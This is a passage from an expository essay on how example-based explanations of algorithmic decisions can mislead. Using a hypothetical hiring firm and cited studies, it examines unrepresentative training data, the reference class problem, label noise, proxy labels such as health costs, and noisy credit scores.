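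A state border has no medical significance in itself, and as with Nora's firm, a comparison with similar patients can still be valid when the proportions in the data are wrong. It is not valid if patients in the missing states differ in some unrecorded way that affects their chance of disease, such as how long they wait before seeing a doctor. An explanation that cited "similar patients" to someone in one of those 34 states would suggest that the model had learned from places like hers, and she would have no way of knowing that this was false.

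In a letter quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*, Kaushal and colleagues said they wanted training data to "mirror the populations for which algorithms ultimately will be used". This is the miniature sense of representativeness. Such data would include patients from the missing states, but still very few from a sparsely populated one.

Global reviews find gaps between countries. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* covers a review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, in which 40.8% of the datasets came from the US and 13.7% from China. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reviews 171 studies of models that had reached clinical use. Of the 164 that reported a location, 28.7% drew their patients from China and 18.9% from the US. High-income and upper-middle-income countries accounted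 for 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries for none. The models were tested on these patients, who may differ from those in the training data. But a doctor in a low-income country who is told that such a tool works for "patients like yours" should know that none of these studies reported testing one in a low-income country.

Of the 171 studies, 83 reported patients' sex. Of those, 53 had a moderate or large imbalance, and in about half of the 53 the majority was male. Checking only for too few women would therefore have missed many of the imbalances.

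### Missing people with a particular outcome

*Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* describes a dataset of brain images and health records. At least 71.7% of its patients came from Massachusetts. Among those who answered a question about ethnicity, 8.6% were Hispanic, compared with 19.1% of Americans and 12% of people in Massachusetts. The shortfall is therefore much larger relative to the country than to the state where most of the patients came from. Age also matters to the comparison, because dementia mainly affects older people, and older Americans are less often Hispanic than younger ones.

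The more serious problem is that Hispanic patients were most underrepresented among people with dementia, making up only 6.2% of that group compared with 11.4% of the people without it. These percentages imply that about 39% of the Hispanic patients had dementia, compared with about 55% of the others. Earlier research had instead found higher rates of dementia among Hispanic people, and the researchers suspect that the discrepancy reflects who seeks treatment.

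This is selection by outcome, the fault that turned a 60% success rate into one third in Nora's firm. If Hispanic people with dementia are less likely to reach the clinic than Hispanic people without it, the records will make the group look healthier than it is. The most similar past cases could then falsely reassure a Hispanic patient, even if every diagnosis was correct. Adding Hispanic patients from the same clinics until they made up 12% or 19% of the data would not help, because the new patients would have been selected in the same way.

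These figures are uncertain because 37% of the answers about ethnicity were blank. The study found that the data's ethnic composition was distorted, but it does not report the model's accuracy for Hispanic patients specifically, so any effect on predictions is inferred.

### Datasets that nobody can audit

The information needed for an audit often doesn't exist. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% did not report patients' ethnicity and 31% did not report their gender. Even among the US studies, 44% omitted ethnicity.

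*Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found that 28 of 37 observational studies and clinical trials of eye-disease software reported the gender of the patients they tested it on. The reviewers could find information about the training data for 27 of the studies, and that information included gender for only seven. An explanation that cites training cases would therefore draw on the group of patients that readers know less about.

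*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* states that it had no ethnicity information for its test data, but describes the data as "deemed free from ethnicity bias". This is unsupported praise, the first of Kruskal and Mosteller's meanings of "representative". If a hospital told a patient on this basis that her comparison cases came from data free of bias, she would be relying on a check that nobody could have made without ethnicity information.

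STANDING Together, an international initiative on health data, published recommendations in December 2024 for people who compile or use datasets. It asks compilers to describe who is in a dataset and who is missing. It asks users to identify groups at risk of harm and check how well a model works for them.

### When balancing the data is not enough

Suresh and Guttag use an invented pair of cases to explain why more data sometimes fails to help. A medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women, so she adds records of more women who had them, and the model improves. Her colleague's model rates women as unsuitable lab technicians. He adds data on many more women, but nothing changes, because the labels are human ratings that already disadvantage women. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the medical model had a representation problem and the hiring model had a measurement problem.

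Balancing training data can fail to improve results for a particular group or source, even without faulty labels. In a chest X-ray experiment by Alloula and colleagues, a larger share of older patients in the training data did not make the model more accurate for them. Liu and He trained one model on each of six image collections and a seventh on equal shares of all six, keeping the total number of images the same. The models had to recognise altered versions of the same image, and lower scores were better. The mixed model had the best average score, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single-collection model. But on every collection, the model trained on that collection alone beat the mixed model.

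For some collections, a model trained only on a similar collection did better than one trained on an equal mixture of all six. On images from LAION, which draws on the same web crawl as DataComp, a model trained only on DataComp scored 1.801, while the mixture scored 1.847 (lower is better), even though a sixth of the mixture came from LAION itself. The mixture also included four sources less similar to LAION. Likewise, a small group of people may get better predictions from plenty of data on a similar group than from a modest quota of its own.

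Choices made in training can also undo some of the benefit of better data. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any one training case. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which it also reduced the influence of under-represented data and made the models less accurate on that data. Hooker and colleagues found that shrinking a model to save memory can have a similar effect, because the smaller model loses what it learned about rare features while keeping what it learned about common ones.

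This matters for attribution claims as well as accuracy. Suppose the firm adds ten more people with foreign degrees to its training set and trains its model with differential privacy to protect them. It could truthfully tell an applicant with a foreign degree that the training set contains several people like her. But differential privacy limits what the model learns from any individual, so the firm would have little basis for saying that those people led to the decision.

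## Who counts as a similar person

A firm that adds ten people with foreign degrees to its files has decided that a foreign degree makes people similar. It could have grouped the same ten by tenure, age or subject, and each grouping would compare an applicant with different people and give a different success rate. This is the *reference class problem*. Everyone belongs to indefinitely many groups with different rates, and the facts alone do not settle which rate applies to the person. The claim that people like Nora tend to do badly has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what makes a person similar to her.

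### One person, many rates

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces the problem to the Victorian logician John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named it. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether an Englishman with consumption should go. Venn thought most people would decide based on the man's disease rather than his nationality, but only because they know something about disease that neither figure contains.

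A different theory of probability does not help. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that every major interpretation of probability needs a further theory about which classes are the right ones, and that the prospects for such a theory are poor. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that in medicine the hard part is deciding which facts should determine a patient's risk, whether the doctor treats that risk as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief.

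Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, presumes that this was the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation, and notes that other doctors might use other categories. In Höltgen's view, every probability depends on the choice of a simplified description of the case and of a rule that turns that description into a number.

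A risk score can hide the choice of whom to compare a person with. Hu imagines eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex, whose members all have a risk score of 8. One member is Emily, a white woman of 20. Among people with her score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The scores are *calibrated* within racial groups and within age groups, meaning that they match the actual rates there. This calibration doesn't determine which of the three different rates to apply to Emily, although writers on fairness often take it to guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group.

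### Kasirzadeh's argument

Kasirzadeh applies the problem to example-based explanations in two short paragraphs. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An example explains a decision only against a background class from which the company draws its similar cases.
2. Nora belongs to many such classes, and the choice among them affects the outcome.
3. One proposed solution is to take the narrowest class with adequate statistics.
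4. That solution needs a criterion of adequacy, which the statistics do not supply.
5. So the comparison rests on a value judgment, which the people affected should be able to examine.

The second premise covers both making a decision and explaining one. If the firm decides by counting matching files, its choice of class can change the decision. But if a neural network has already rejected Nora, the firm's choice of whom to compare her with changes only the explanation she hears. Kasirzadeh's worry that companies could hide their real grounds, as in the example of John's age and salary, is about choosing examples for an explanation. Even a perfect theory of reference classes wouldn't remove that worry, because a firm could still ignore the theory when choosing them.

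The fourth premise is right that no number of files is adequate in itself. Kasirzadeh calls such concerns "undecidable", which seems too strong. People can argue sensibly about how much evidence a decision needs, though the answer can determine whether Nora gets the job.

### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Reichenbach's example of a man of forty who has tuberculosis. Should we estimate his chance of dying from the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis? Reichenbach thought the answer was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics."

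Suppose the firm has files on 200 past employees with Nora's tenure, and 120 of them (60%) succeeded. Based on this group, the firm would hire her. But Nora also took a career break, as did ten of the 200, and only four of those ten (40%) succeeded. If the firm compared her with this narrower group, it would reject her.

The narrower class describes Nora better but contains only ten files. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, compared with about 53% to 67% for the broader class. Even if people with career breaks succeeded as often as everyone else, a sample of ten would still include four or fewer successes about one time in six.

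Whether Reichenbach's rule gets Nora hired depends on how the firm defines "reliable". A firm that requires at least five files uses the narrow class and rejects her, while a firm that requires 30 uses the broad class and hires her. A firm might instead require an interval that excludes its 50% hiring threshold. The broad class meets this requirement, but the narrow class would need roughly 100 files on people with career breaks to meet it at the recorded rate of 40%.

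Nor does the firm have to pick one class. Venn described the choice as a trade between quantity and quality, in which one widens the class for as long as the extra cases are worth the loss of resemblance. Statisticians often blend the two rates instead. The firm could treat the broad class as worth m extra files with a success rate of 60%, which gives

(4 + 0.6m) / (10 + m).

The estimate is 47% with m = 5, so the firm rejects Nora, and 53% with m = 20, so the firm hires her. The decision changes at m = 10. This method is better than choosing a class outright because it uses all the files, but the firm still has to decide how much it can learn from people without career breaks about people with them. Data on how much success rates usually vary between such groups would help, if the firm has them.

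Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain why a group of similar people has to include some who differ from the person being assessed. An insurer estimating whether a customer will die within a year, for example, will find nobody identical to her in every way, and there are many ways to choose which differences to allow. They add that training a model amounts to forming such groups automatically and does not avoid the problem of choosing.

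Widening the comparison class affects people unequally. Of the 200 employees with Nora's tenure, 190 had no career break. An applicant without a break is therefore compared almost entirely with people like her, and removing the other ten would raise the success rate only from 60% to 61%. For Nora, 95% of the comparison group differ from her in a way that may matter. Using the broad class helps her here, but in a firm where 45% of that class succeeded and 80% of people with career breaks would do well, it would exclude a group of mostly good employees. In both firms, nearly all the error from using the wrong class is in decisions about people with career breaks.

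### Classes that overlap

Reichenbach's rule also assumes that one class is narrower than the others. Venn's Englishman belongs to two classes, Englishmen and consumptives, and neither contains the other. There may be no figures for consumptive Englishmen, the obvious class to use instead.

Roth and Tolbert give an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid for admission. Ten of the people there were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he did not pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is grouped with the whole crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians.

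Combined, these figures show that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine paying Scouts and the two paying Canadians would be 11 different people, but only ten people paid. Real files will seldom settle a case this way, but the rates for overlapping classes can limit the possible rates in their intersection. Contrary to the common view, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) argues that when two classes conflict and there are no precise figures for their intersection, one can often still draw a reasonable conclusion about a class more specific than either.

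### How a distance chooses the class

A program that retrieves similar cases makes these choices without displaying them. It usually uses a weighted Euclidean distance, which multiplies the squared difference in each feature by a weight that determines how much the feature counts. Leaving out a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Changing a feature's units or scale also changes its effective weight, which is how the two lenders imagined by Barocas and colleagues arrived at different explanations.

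Dodge uses a diagram to show how leaving out a feature can reorder the neighbours. The same can happen to Nora's neighbours. Suppose three past employees differ from her by the following numbers of years.

| Employee | Gap in tenure | Gap in length of career break | Distance on both | Distance on tenure only | Distance on break only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
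| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A is the most similar when the program uses both features. If the firm never recorded career breaks, C is the most similar, and if it ignores tenure, B is. Rescaling a feature can also change the ranking. If the program divides the gap in career breaks by three, perhaps because breaks vary three times as much as tenure in the firm's files, C is at a distance of 1 and A at 1.05. If A and B did badly and C did well, this routine scaling decision replaces a discouraging example with an encouraging one.

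Dodge also notes that the same distance can mean different things in different places. A difference of one year may reverse the outcome near the line where the model's decision changes, but it changes nothing far from that line. Leake agrees that these difficulties are real, but replies that researchers have found workable features in many fields and that a system can explain how it measures similarity.

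### Recorded features or the model's own view

A programmer can take the weights from the model instead of setting them by hand. A *twin system* pairs an opaque model with a case-based system that measures similarity by the factors the model uses. Comparing cases by a network's internal numbers serves a similar purpose.

Suppose the firm's model ignores career breaks. A twin system would show Nora employee C, who never took one. A search that weights all recorded features equally would show her employee A, whose break was nearly as long as hers. Showing her A seems more considerate, but it would falsely suggest that the model took her break into account. C is a poor comparison, but it accurately reflects that the model ignores her break, which she could object to.

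| Claim | Distance on recorded features | Distance in the model's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Supported | Supported |
| Attribution | Not supported, unless the model votes by this distance | Partly supported: it shows whom the model treats alike, not which cases shaped it |
| Evidential | Supported if the weighted features track success and there are enough sound cases | Supported if the model's own groupings track success and there are enough sound cases |
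| Justification | Also needs a defence of the features and a link to the model's decision | Also needs a defence of what the model treats as similar |

Leake distinguishes coupling the search to the model from explaining why the retrieved cases are relevant, and a system can do either without the other. To explain relevance, a system might state its criteria for similarity or show cases that mark where the decision changes. Someone who knows the field can then judge the comparison. A note that the system ignored career breaks would help Nora more than a second example.

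### Choosing the comparison afterwards

A firm that wants to defend a rejection can also search for a class that supports it. Nora's CV has five items, and the firm can match or ignore each one, which gives it 32 possible classes. Suppose it looks at ten classes of ten files each, with no files in common, and the true success rate in every class is 60%. The chance that at least one class has an observed success rate of 40% or less is about 84%. Real classes share members, which lowers this chance, but the firm also has more than ten classes to try.

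Even if every file in the class the firm finally reports were accurate and the reported rate were correct, the rate would be worthless as evidence about Nora's prospects, because the firm would probably have found something similar whatever they were. This goes beyond Kasirzadeh's worry about concealment, since the search creates apparent support where there was none. Fixing a rule for choosing the class before anyone looks at the outcomes would prevent this, though the rule itself could still be badly chosen.

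### Defending a class

One way to defend a reference class is to appeal to causes. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* argues that statistical relevance doesn't distinguish features that help predict an event from those that help explain it, and proposes causal relevance for explanation. On this view, Nora's career break belongs in the comparison if career breaks affect how people perform, for example by letting their skills go out of date.

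Roth and Tolbert use a case from the historian John Hope Franklin to show why the distinction between causes and predictors matters. Franklin, who was Black, was walking through his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race carried some statistical information. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. A uniform doesn't cause anyone to be an attendant, yet it was by far the better predictor. Because good predictors need not be causes, causal relevance is better suited to claims about why people succeed than to claims about how often they do.

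It also requires knowledge that is rarely in personnel files, and it doesn't produce more cases. If breaks do affect performance, the firm still has only ten people to learn from. A causal class can still be unfair if, for instance, people returning from breaks did badly because managers gave them the worst assignments.

The other defence is predictive success. Roth and Tolbert accept that no statistical method can determine the right class for one person, but argue that the problem shrinks when a firm makes many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of success and another gives them 40%. Once the firm counts how many succeed, it will find that at least one model was wrong by ten percentage points or more on average, and correcting that model reduces its squared error. The firm can repeat this only a limited number of times, because the error can't fall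 below zero, and by the end the two models seldom disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate, leaving out constant factors, that about 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models to within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

This is a strong answer to the fear that large-scale prediction is arbitrary throughout, but it is less helpful for small groups. People with career breaks are 5% of the files on Nora's tenure, so if applicants have the same mix, two models could meet that standard and still disagree about every applicant with a career break. The method can check rare groups separately, but the rarer the group, the more data it needs. It also needs outcomes for the people in dispute, which the firm lacks for anyone it rejected. Hu objects that checking more groups may make a score more accurate without giving it a single meaning, because an imperfect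 model is always wrong for some groups.

Höltgen's account suggests why predictive success satisfies firms more easily than applicants. Predictions are useful, in this view, when they add up to the number of events that occur,

p₁ + … + pₙ = y₁ + … + yₙ,

where each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Such predictions give the number of successes without identifying the people who will succeed. For the 200 employees with Nora's tenure, a flat rate of 60% predicts 120 successes. A rate of 40% for the ten with career breaks and 61% for the other 190 predicts 120 as well. A firm that hires hundreds of people could reasonably be content with either set of figures, but only one of them gets Nora the job.

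## How errors in the records change decisions about individuals

After the firm decides whom to compare Nora with, it still has to trust the outcomes recorded in those people's files. In an earlier example, managers recorded ten successes out of 60 as failures, and the firm rejected her as a result. If the ten errors had been spread over both successes and failures, the firm would have hired her.

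### The same number of errors, different decisions

Suppose the firm has plenty of files on people like Nora, 60% of whom succeed in the job, and 18% of the labels are wrong. If successes and failures are equally likely to have a wrong label, the recorded share of successes is

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.564,

and the firm hires her. If every error marks a success as a failure, the recorded share is 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42, and the firm rejects her. An audit that reported only that 82% of the labels were correct could not tell these two sets of files apart.

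In general, let ρ₁ be the probability that a true success has a wrong label and ρ₀ the same probability for a true failure. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, write the recorded share of successes as

η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀.

In the one-sided case, ρ₀ is zero and ρ₁ is 0.3, because the errors affect 18 of every 60 successes. With 18% of labels wrong, the firm rejects Nora whenever more than about 78% of the errors fall on successes.

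One-sided errors would get Nora rejected if they affected only 10% of the labels, while evenly spread errors would have to affect half. A wrong label also affects the decision more than a missing file does. Selection by outcome removes a success from the count, but recording a success as a failure both removes a success and adds a failure, so ten wrong labels had the same effect on Nora as twenty missing files.

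### When a vote survives wrong labels

A vote among nearest neighbours predicts what the files would record, and Cannings and colleagues work out when the best prediction of that is also the best prediction of what really happens. Provided that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1, the two agree for a person with features x if

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)] < 1.

If errors are equally likely for both outcomes, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any error rate below one half. In Nora's one-sided case, the left side is 0.3/(0.2 × 0.7), or about 2.1, so the condition fails.

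The term 2η(x) − 1 measures how far a case is from an even chance, so errors in the records change decisions most easily in close cases. If managers record 30% of successes as failures, people with a 90% chance of success still have a recorded rate of 63%, and the firm hires them. The firm would reject people with a 40% chance even if the records were correct. The errors harm good but not outstanding candidates, whose true chance is between 50% and about 71%.

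Even if the errors are spread evenly, an error rate of 18% shrinks Nora's margin over the threshold from 10 percentage points to 6.4. The firm would then need about two and a half times as many matching files to be as sure of the right decision as it would be with error-free records.

This tolerance also depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues simulated a problem in which one outcome was nine times as common as the other and reversed 30% of the labels at random. As the data grew, nearest neighbours and support vector machines came close to the lowest possible error rate of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates the outcomes with a straight line, did not, because the errors make the rare outcome look more common than it is and put the line in the wrong place however much data there is. So a firm can't assume that random errors will cancel out just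 because they would in a vote.

Cannings and colleagues show that errors can even improve decisions when wrong labels near the threshold tend to agree with the best prediction. Suppose managers expect people with CVs like Nora's to do well and therefore record 30% of their failures as successes. The recorded success rate for this group rises from 60% to 72%, so Nora is less likely to be wrongly rejected by chance. But the same errors make the explanation worse, because showing Nora these files would overstate her prospects.

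### Four kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels *label noise* and classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. The table follows the scheme in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with examples from the firm.

| Type | The chance of a wrong label depends on | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A clerk mistypes one outcome in 50 |
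| Outcome-dependent | The true outcome | Managers overlook quiet successes but notice every failure |
| Group-dependent | The true outcome and the person's group | Managers overlook successes mainly among women |
| Individual | The true outcome and all the person's features | Errors are common for people in unusual roles under a new manager |

Each type includes the ones above it as special cases. The later types are more realistic but harder to estimate, because the firm needs error rates for ever smaller sets of people.

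Group-dependent noise complicates the advice to compare people with the narrowest class that has adequate statistics. Suppose the 100 files that match Nora's cover 50 women and 50 men, and 30 of each succeeded. Managers recorded nine of the women's successes as failures and made no mistakes about the men. The files therefore show success for 42% of the women, 60% of the men and 51% of everyone. A firm that compares Nora with the whole group hires her, and a firm that compares her only with women rejects her. The narrower class is worse here because gender predicts errors in the records but not performance.

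If the firm knew both error rates, it could reverse the formula and recover the true success rate:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₁ = 0.3 and ρ₀ = 0, the correction turns a recorded rate of 42% back into the true rate of 60%. But if the firm knows from an audit only that 18% of labels are wrong, and assumes that the errors are uniform, it calculates (0.42 − 0.18)/0.64, or 37.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. The firm can't detect this mistake from the files alone, because a recorded rate of 42% is equally consistent with accurate labels and a true rate of 42%.

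### Better predictions from the same wrong labels

Correcting for wrong labels can work well when the error rates are known. Nagaraj and colleagues tested how well this works for individual patients, using five medical datasets whose labels they treated as true. They changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative and left the negative labels unchanged. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on each version, either ignoring the noise or using an established correction, which adjusts the measure of error so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average.

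The table gives the results for logistic regression with 40% of positive labels changed. True error is the percentage of training cases where the model's prediction differed from the original label.

| Dataset | Cases | True error, noise ignored | True error, noise corrected | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock (eICU) | 3,456 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Shock (MIMIC) | 15,254 | 34.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
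| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 19.7 |
| Mortality | 20,334 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| SUPPORT | 9,696 | 44.2 | 33.9 | 19.6 |

On the mortality data, the correction removed almost all the damage, giving an error of 19.4%, close to the 19.0% that the same method achieved with only 5% of positive labels changed. The correction made little difference at that low noise level, and on the SUPPORT data it raised the error slightly, from 33.1% to 33.7%.

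*Regret*, in the last column, stayed the same whether or not the model corrected for noise. A case counts towards regret if a wrong prediction looks right, or a right one looks wrong, when checked against the recorded label. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the people affected as subject to a "lottery of mistakes", because nobody can foresee which predictions will be wrong.

The constant figure follows almost directly from the definition and does not mean that the correction failed. With yes-or-no labels, comparing a prediction with the label gives the wrong verdict exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts, so improving the model could not reduce the figure. About half the cases in each dataset were positive, so changing 40% of the positive labels made roughly 20% of all labels wrong, and with them the same share of verdicts.

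The 19.5% is therefore not the share of patients who received an unforeseeable mistake. The reported error rates imply that, on the mortality data, the correction reduced wrong predictions that looked right from about 12.5% of cases to 4%, and increased right predictions that looked wrong from about 7% to 15.5%. The paper's measure of unseen mistakes, *overreliance*, fell from 17.3% to 5.8%. The paper defines overreliance as a share of all predictions, but the figures are consistent only if it is a share of the predictions that looked right.

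Nagaraj and colleagues also report that more than half the cases in every dataset were *susceptible* to regret, even with only 5% of positive labels changed. A case is susceptible if its label has any chance of being wrong, which includes every case with a negative label, since any of those labels could originally have been positive. On the mortality data at the lowest noise level, 52.2% of cases were susceptible but only 2.2% had wrong labels, so a susceptible case had about a 4% chance of being wrong. The share of susceptible cases therefore shows how many patients' labels are in doubt, but very little about how serious that doubt is for any one patient.

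Doubt about the labels matters more for explanations that cite past cases than for predictions. At the highest noise level, about 28% of the negative labels in the mortality data were false. A corrected model could still predict well, but a program that showed a doctor the most similar patient with a negative label would still rely on those labels.

To find doubtful cases, Nagaraj and colleagues use the assumed error rates to generate many plausible sets of corrected labels, retrain the model on each, and count how often its prediction for a case disagrees with that case's corrected label. On one of the shock datasets, dropping the 20% of training cases with the most disagreement reduced test error by 14.9% compared with using a standard measure of confidence. A hospital could use the same score to avoid displaying doubtful cases. But the method needs the right noise model, which the researchers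 knew here because they had added the errors themselves.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A label can also correctly record something other than what the decision is about. Researchers call such a label a *proxy*. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the program predicted how much a patient would cost.

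"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared risk scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The scores predicted costs accurately, but were much less accurate about illness. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of unequal access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at each score, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

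Changing the label helped, whereas a larger sample or more careful record-keeping would not have, because the recorded costs were correct and the program did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues used the same patients to train one model to predict total costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score as White patients by 84%.

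An example-based explanation can present a fact about spending as a fact about health by changing a single word. A hospital does this if it tells a patient that "similar patients did not need extra care" when its files show only that those patients were cheap to treat. For a Black patient, those similar patients may have been cheap to treat because they could not get care.

Later work has found that extra information can be harmful when a model is trained to predict a proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely. If where people live has little effect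 on how they behave, adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests will improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

They proved that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error, adding features does not worsen predictions in this way. They then tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted costs, one from 150 features and the other from only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

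The measure of need in that test is also partly a proxy, because a disease appears in the records only after it is diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated the risk for every racial group when judged against blood tests as well as diagnoses. The underestimate was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model took race into account. Counts of diagnosed conditions may therefore understate the gap in health between Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues guarded against this by also checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

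*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) instead proposes keeping the proxy and modeling how it relates to the true outcome. This makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to supply them. Nora's firm can likewise either look for a better label than performance reviews or estimate how managers' ratings differ from performance.

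### Noise in the features

The information used to predict a label can be poor even when the label itself is accurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this in American mortgage lending, using credit reports on 50 million people. Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so the researchers looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among minority or low-income applicants, a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at separating people who later defaulted from those who didn't. Using a separate model of lenders' decisions, the researchers estimated that the random error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

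Random error of this kind can hurt a group even if the scores are right on average. Suppose two groups each contain equal numbers of reliable borrowers, who repay 80% of the time, and unreliable ones, who repay 20% of the time. A good or bad score identifies the type correctly 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A borrower with a good score then has a 74% chance of repaying in the first group and 56% in the second. For a borrower with a bad score, the chances are 26% and 44%. A lender that requires a 40% chance rejects people with bad scores in the first group and approves everyone in the second. A lender that requires 70% approves half of the first group and nobody from the second, so noise does the most harm to people who need to stand out from their group to be approved.

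Part of the cause was *thin files*, which record few loans or few years of borrowing. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority borrowers more weight, barely narrowed the gap, while differences in what the files contained explained about half of it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI writes in its account of the study that the problem was especially bad for people with limited files and one or two blemishes. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. But people who can't get credit can't build the records that would make their scores more precise.

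A thin credit file is a poor basis for comparison as well as prediction. A program that measures the distance between records will treat two people with almost empty files as similar, even if their incomes and habits have little in common. If a bank presents one of them as "a similar borrower who defaulted", the comparison is based mainly on information missing from both files.

### Which errors to tolerate

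A firm can't remove every error, so it has to decide which ones it would rather make. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely settles a hypothesis, so a scientist has to judge when it is strong enough, and that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Kasirzadeh extends the argument to algorithms, "with a stretch of the imagination", and holds that ethical, political and social values should matter more than accuracy or consistency in choosing between types of error.

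The stretch is small in a case like Nora's, because the values appear in the decision rule as numbers. Let C₀₁ be the cost of a false positive, which here is a bad hire, and C₁₀ the cost of a false negative, a missed good one. The earlier comparison of expected costs then becomes a general rule, which is to hire when

η > C₀₁ / (C₀₁ + C₁₀).

If a bad hire costs twice as much as a missed good one, the threshold is two thirds, and the firm rejects Nora on flawless data.

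Whether errors in the records change the decision about Nora also depends on the costs of hiring mistakes. The one-sided errors lower her recorded chance from 60% to 42%, so they change the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures. If a bad hire costs less than about 0.7 times as much as a missed good one, the firm hires her despite the errors, and if it costs more than 1.5 times as much, the firm rejects her even with accurate records. Uniform noise can also change the decision at some thresholds. If a bad hire costs 1.4 times as much as a missed good one, the threshold is about 58%, so the firm hires Nora when the records are accurate but rejects her when uniform noise of 18% lowers her recorded chance to 56.4%.

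Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's view in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. In the firm's case, the people who compile the files should record what happened, the model should estimate the chance of success, and managers should set the threshold openly. This is good, if limited, advice, because a threshold is easier to state, dispute and change than a preference hidden in thousands of labels.

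Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability is itself a judgment that the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas made a more practical reply in 2000, arguing that scientists also risk error when they describe the evidence. In her main example, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to count the borderline slides, at the risk of either missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

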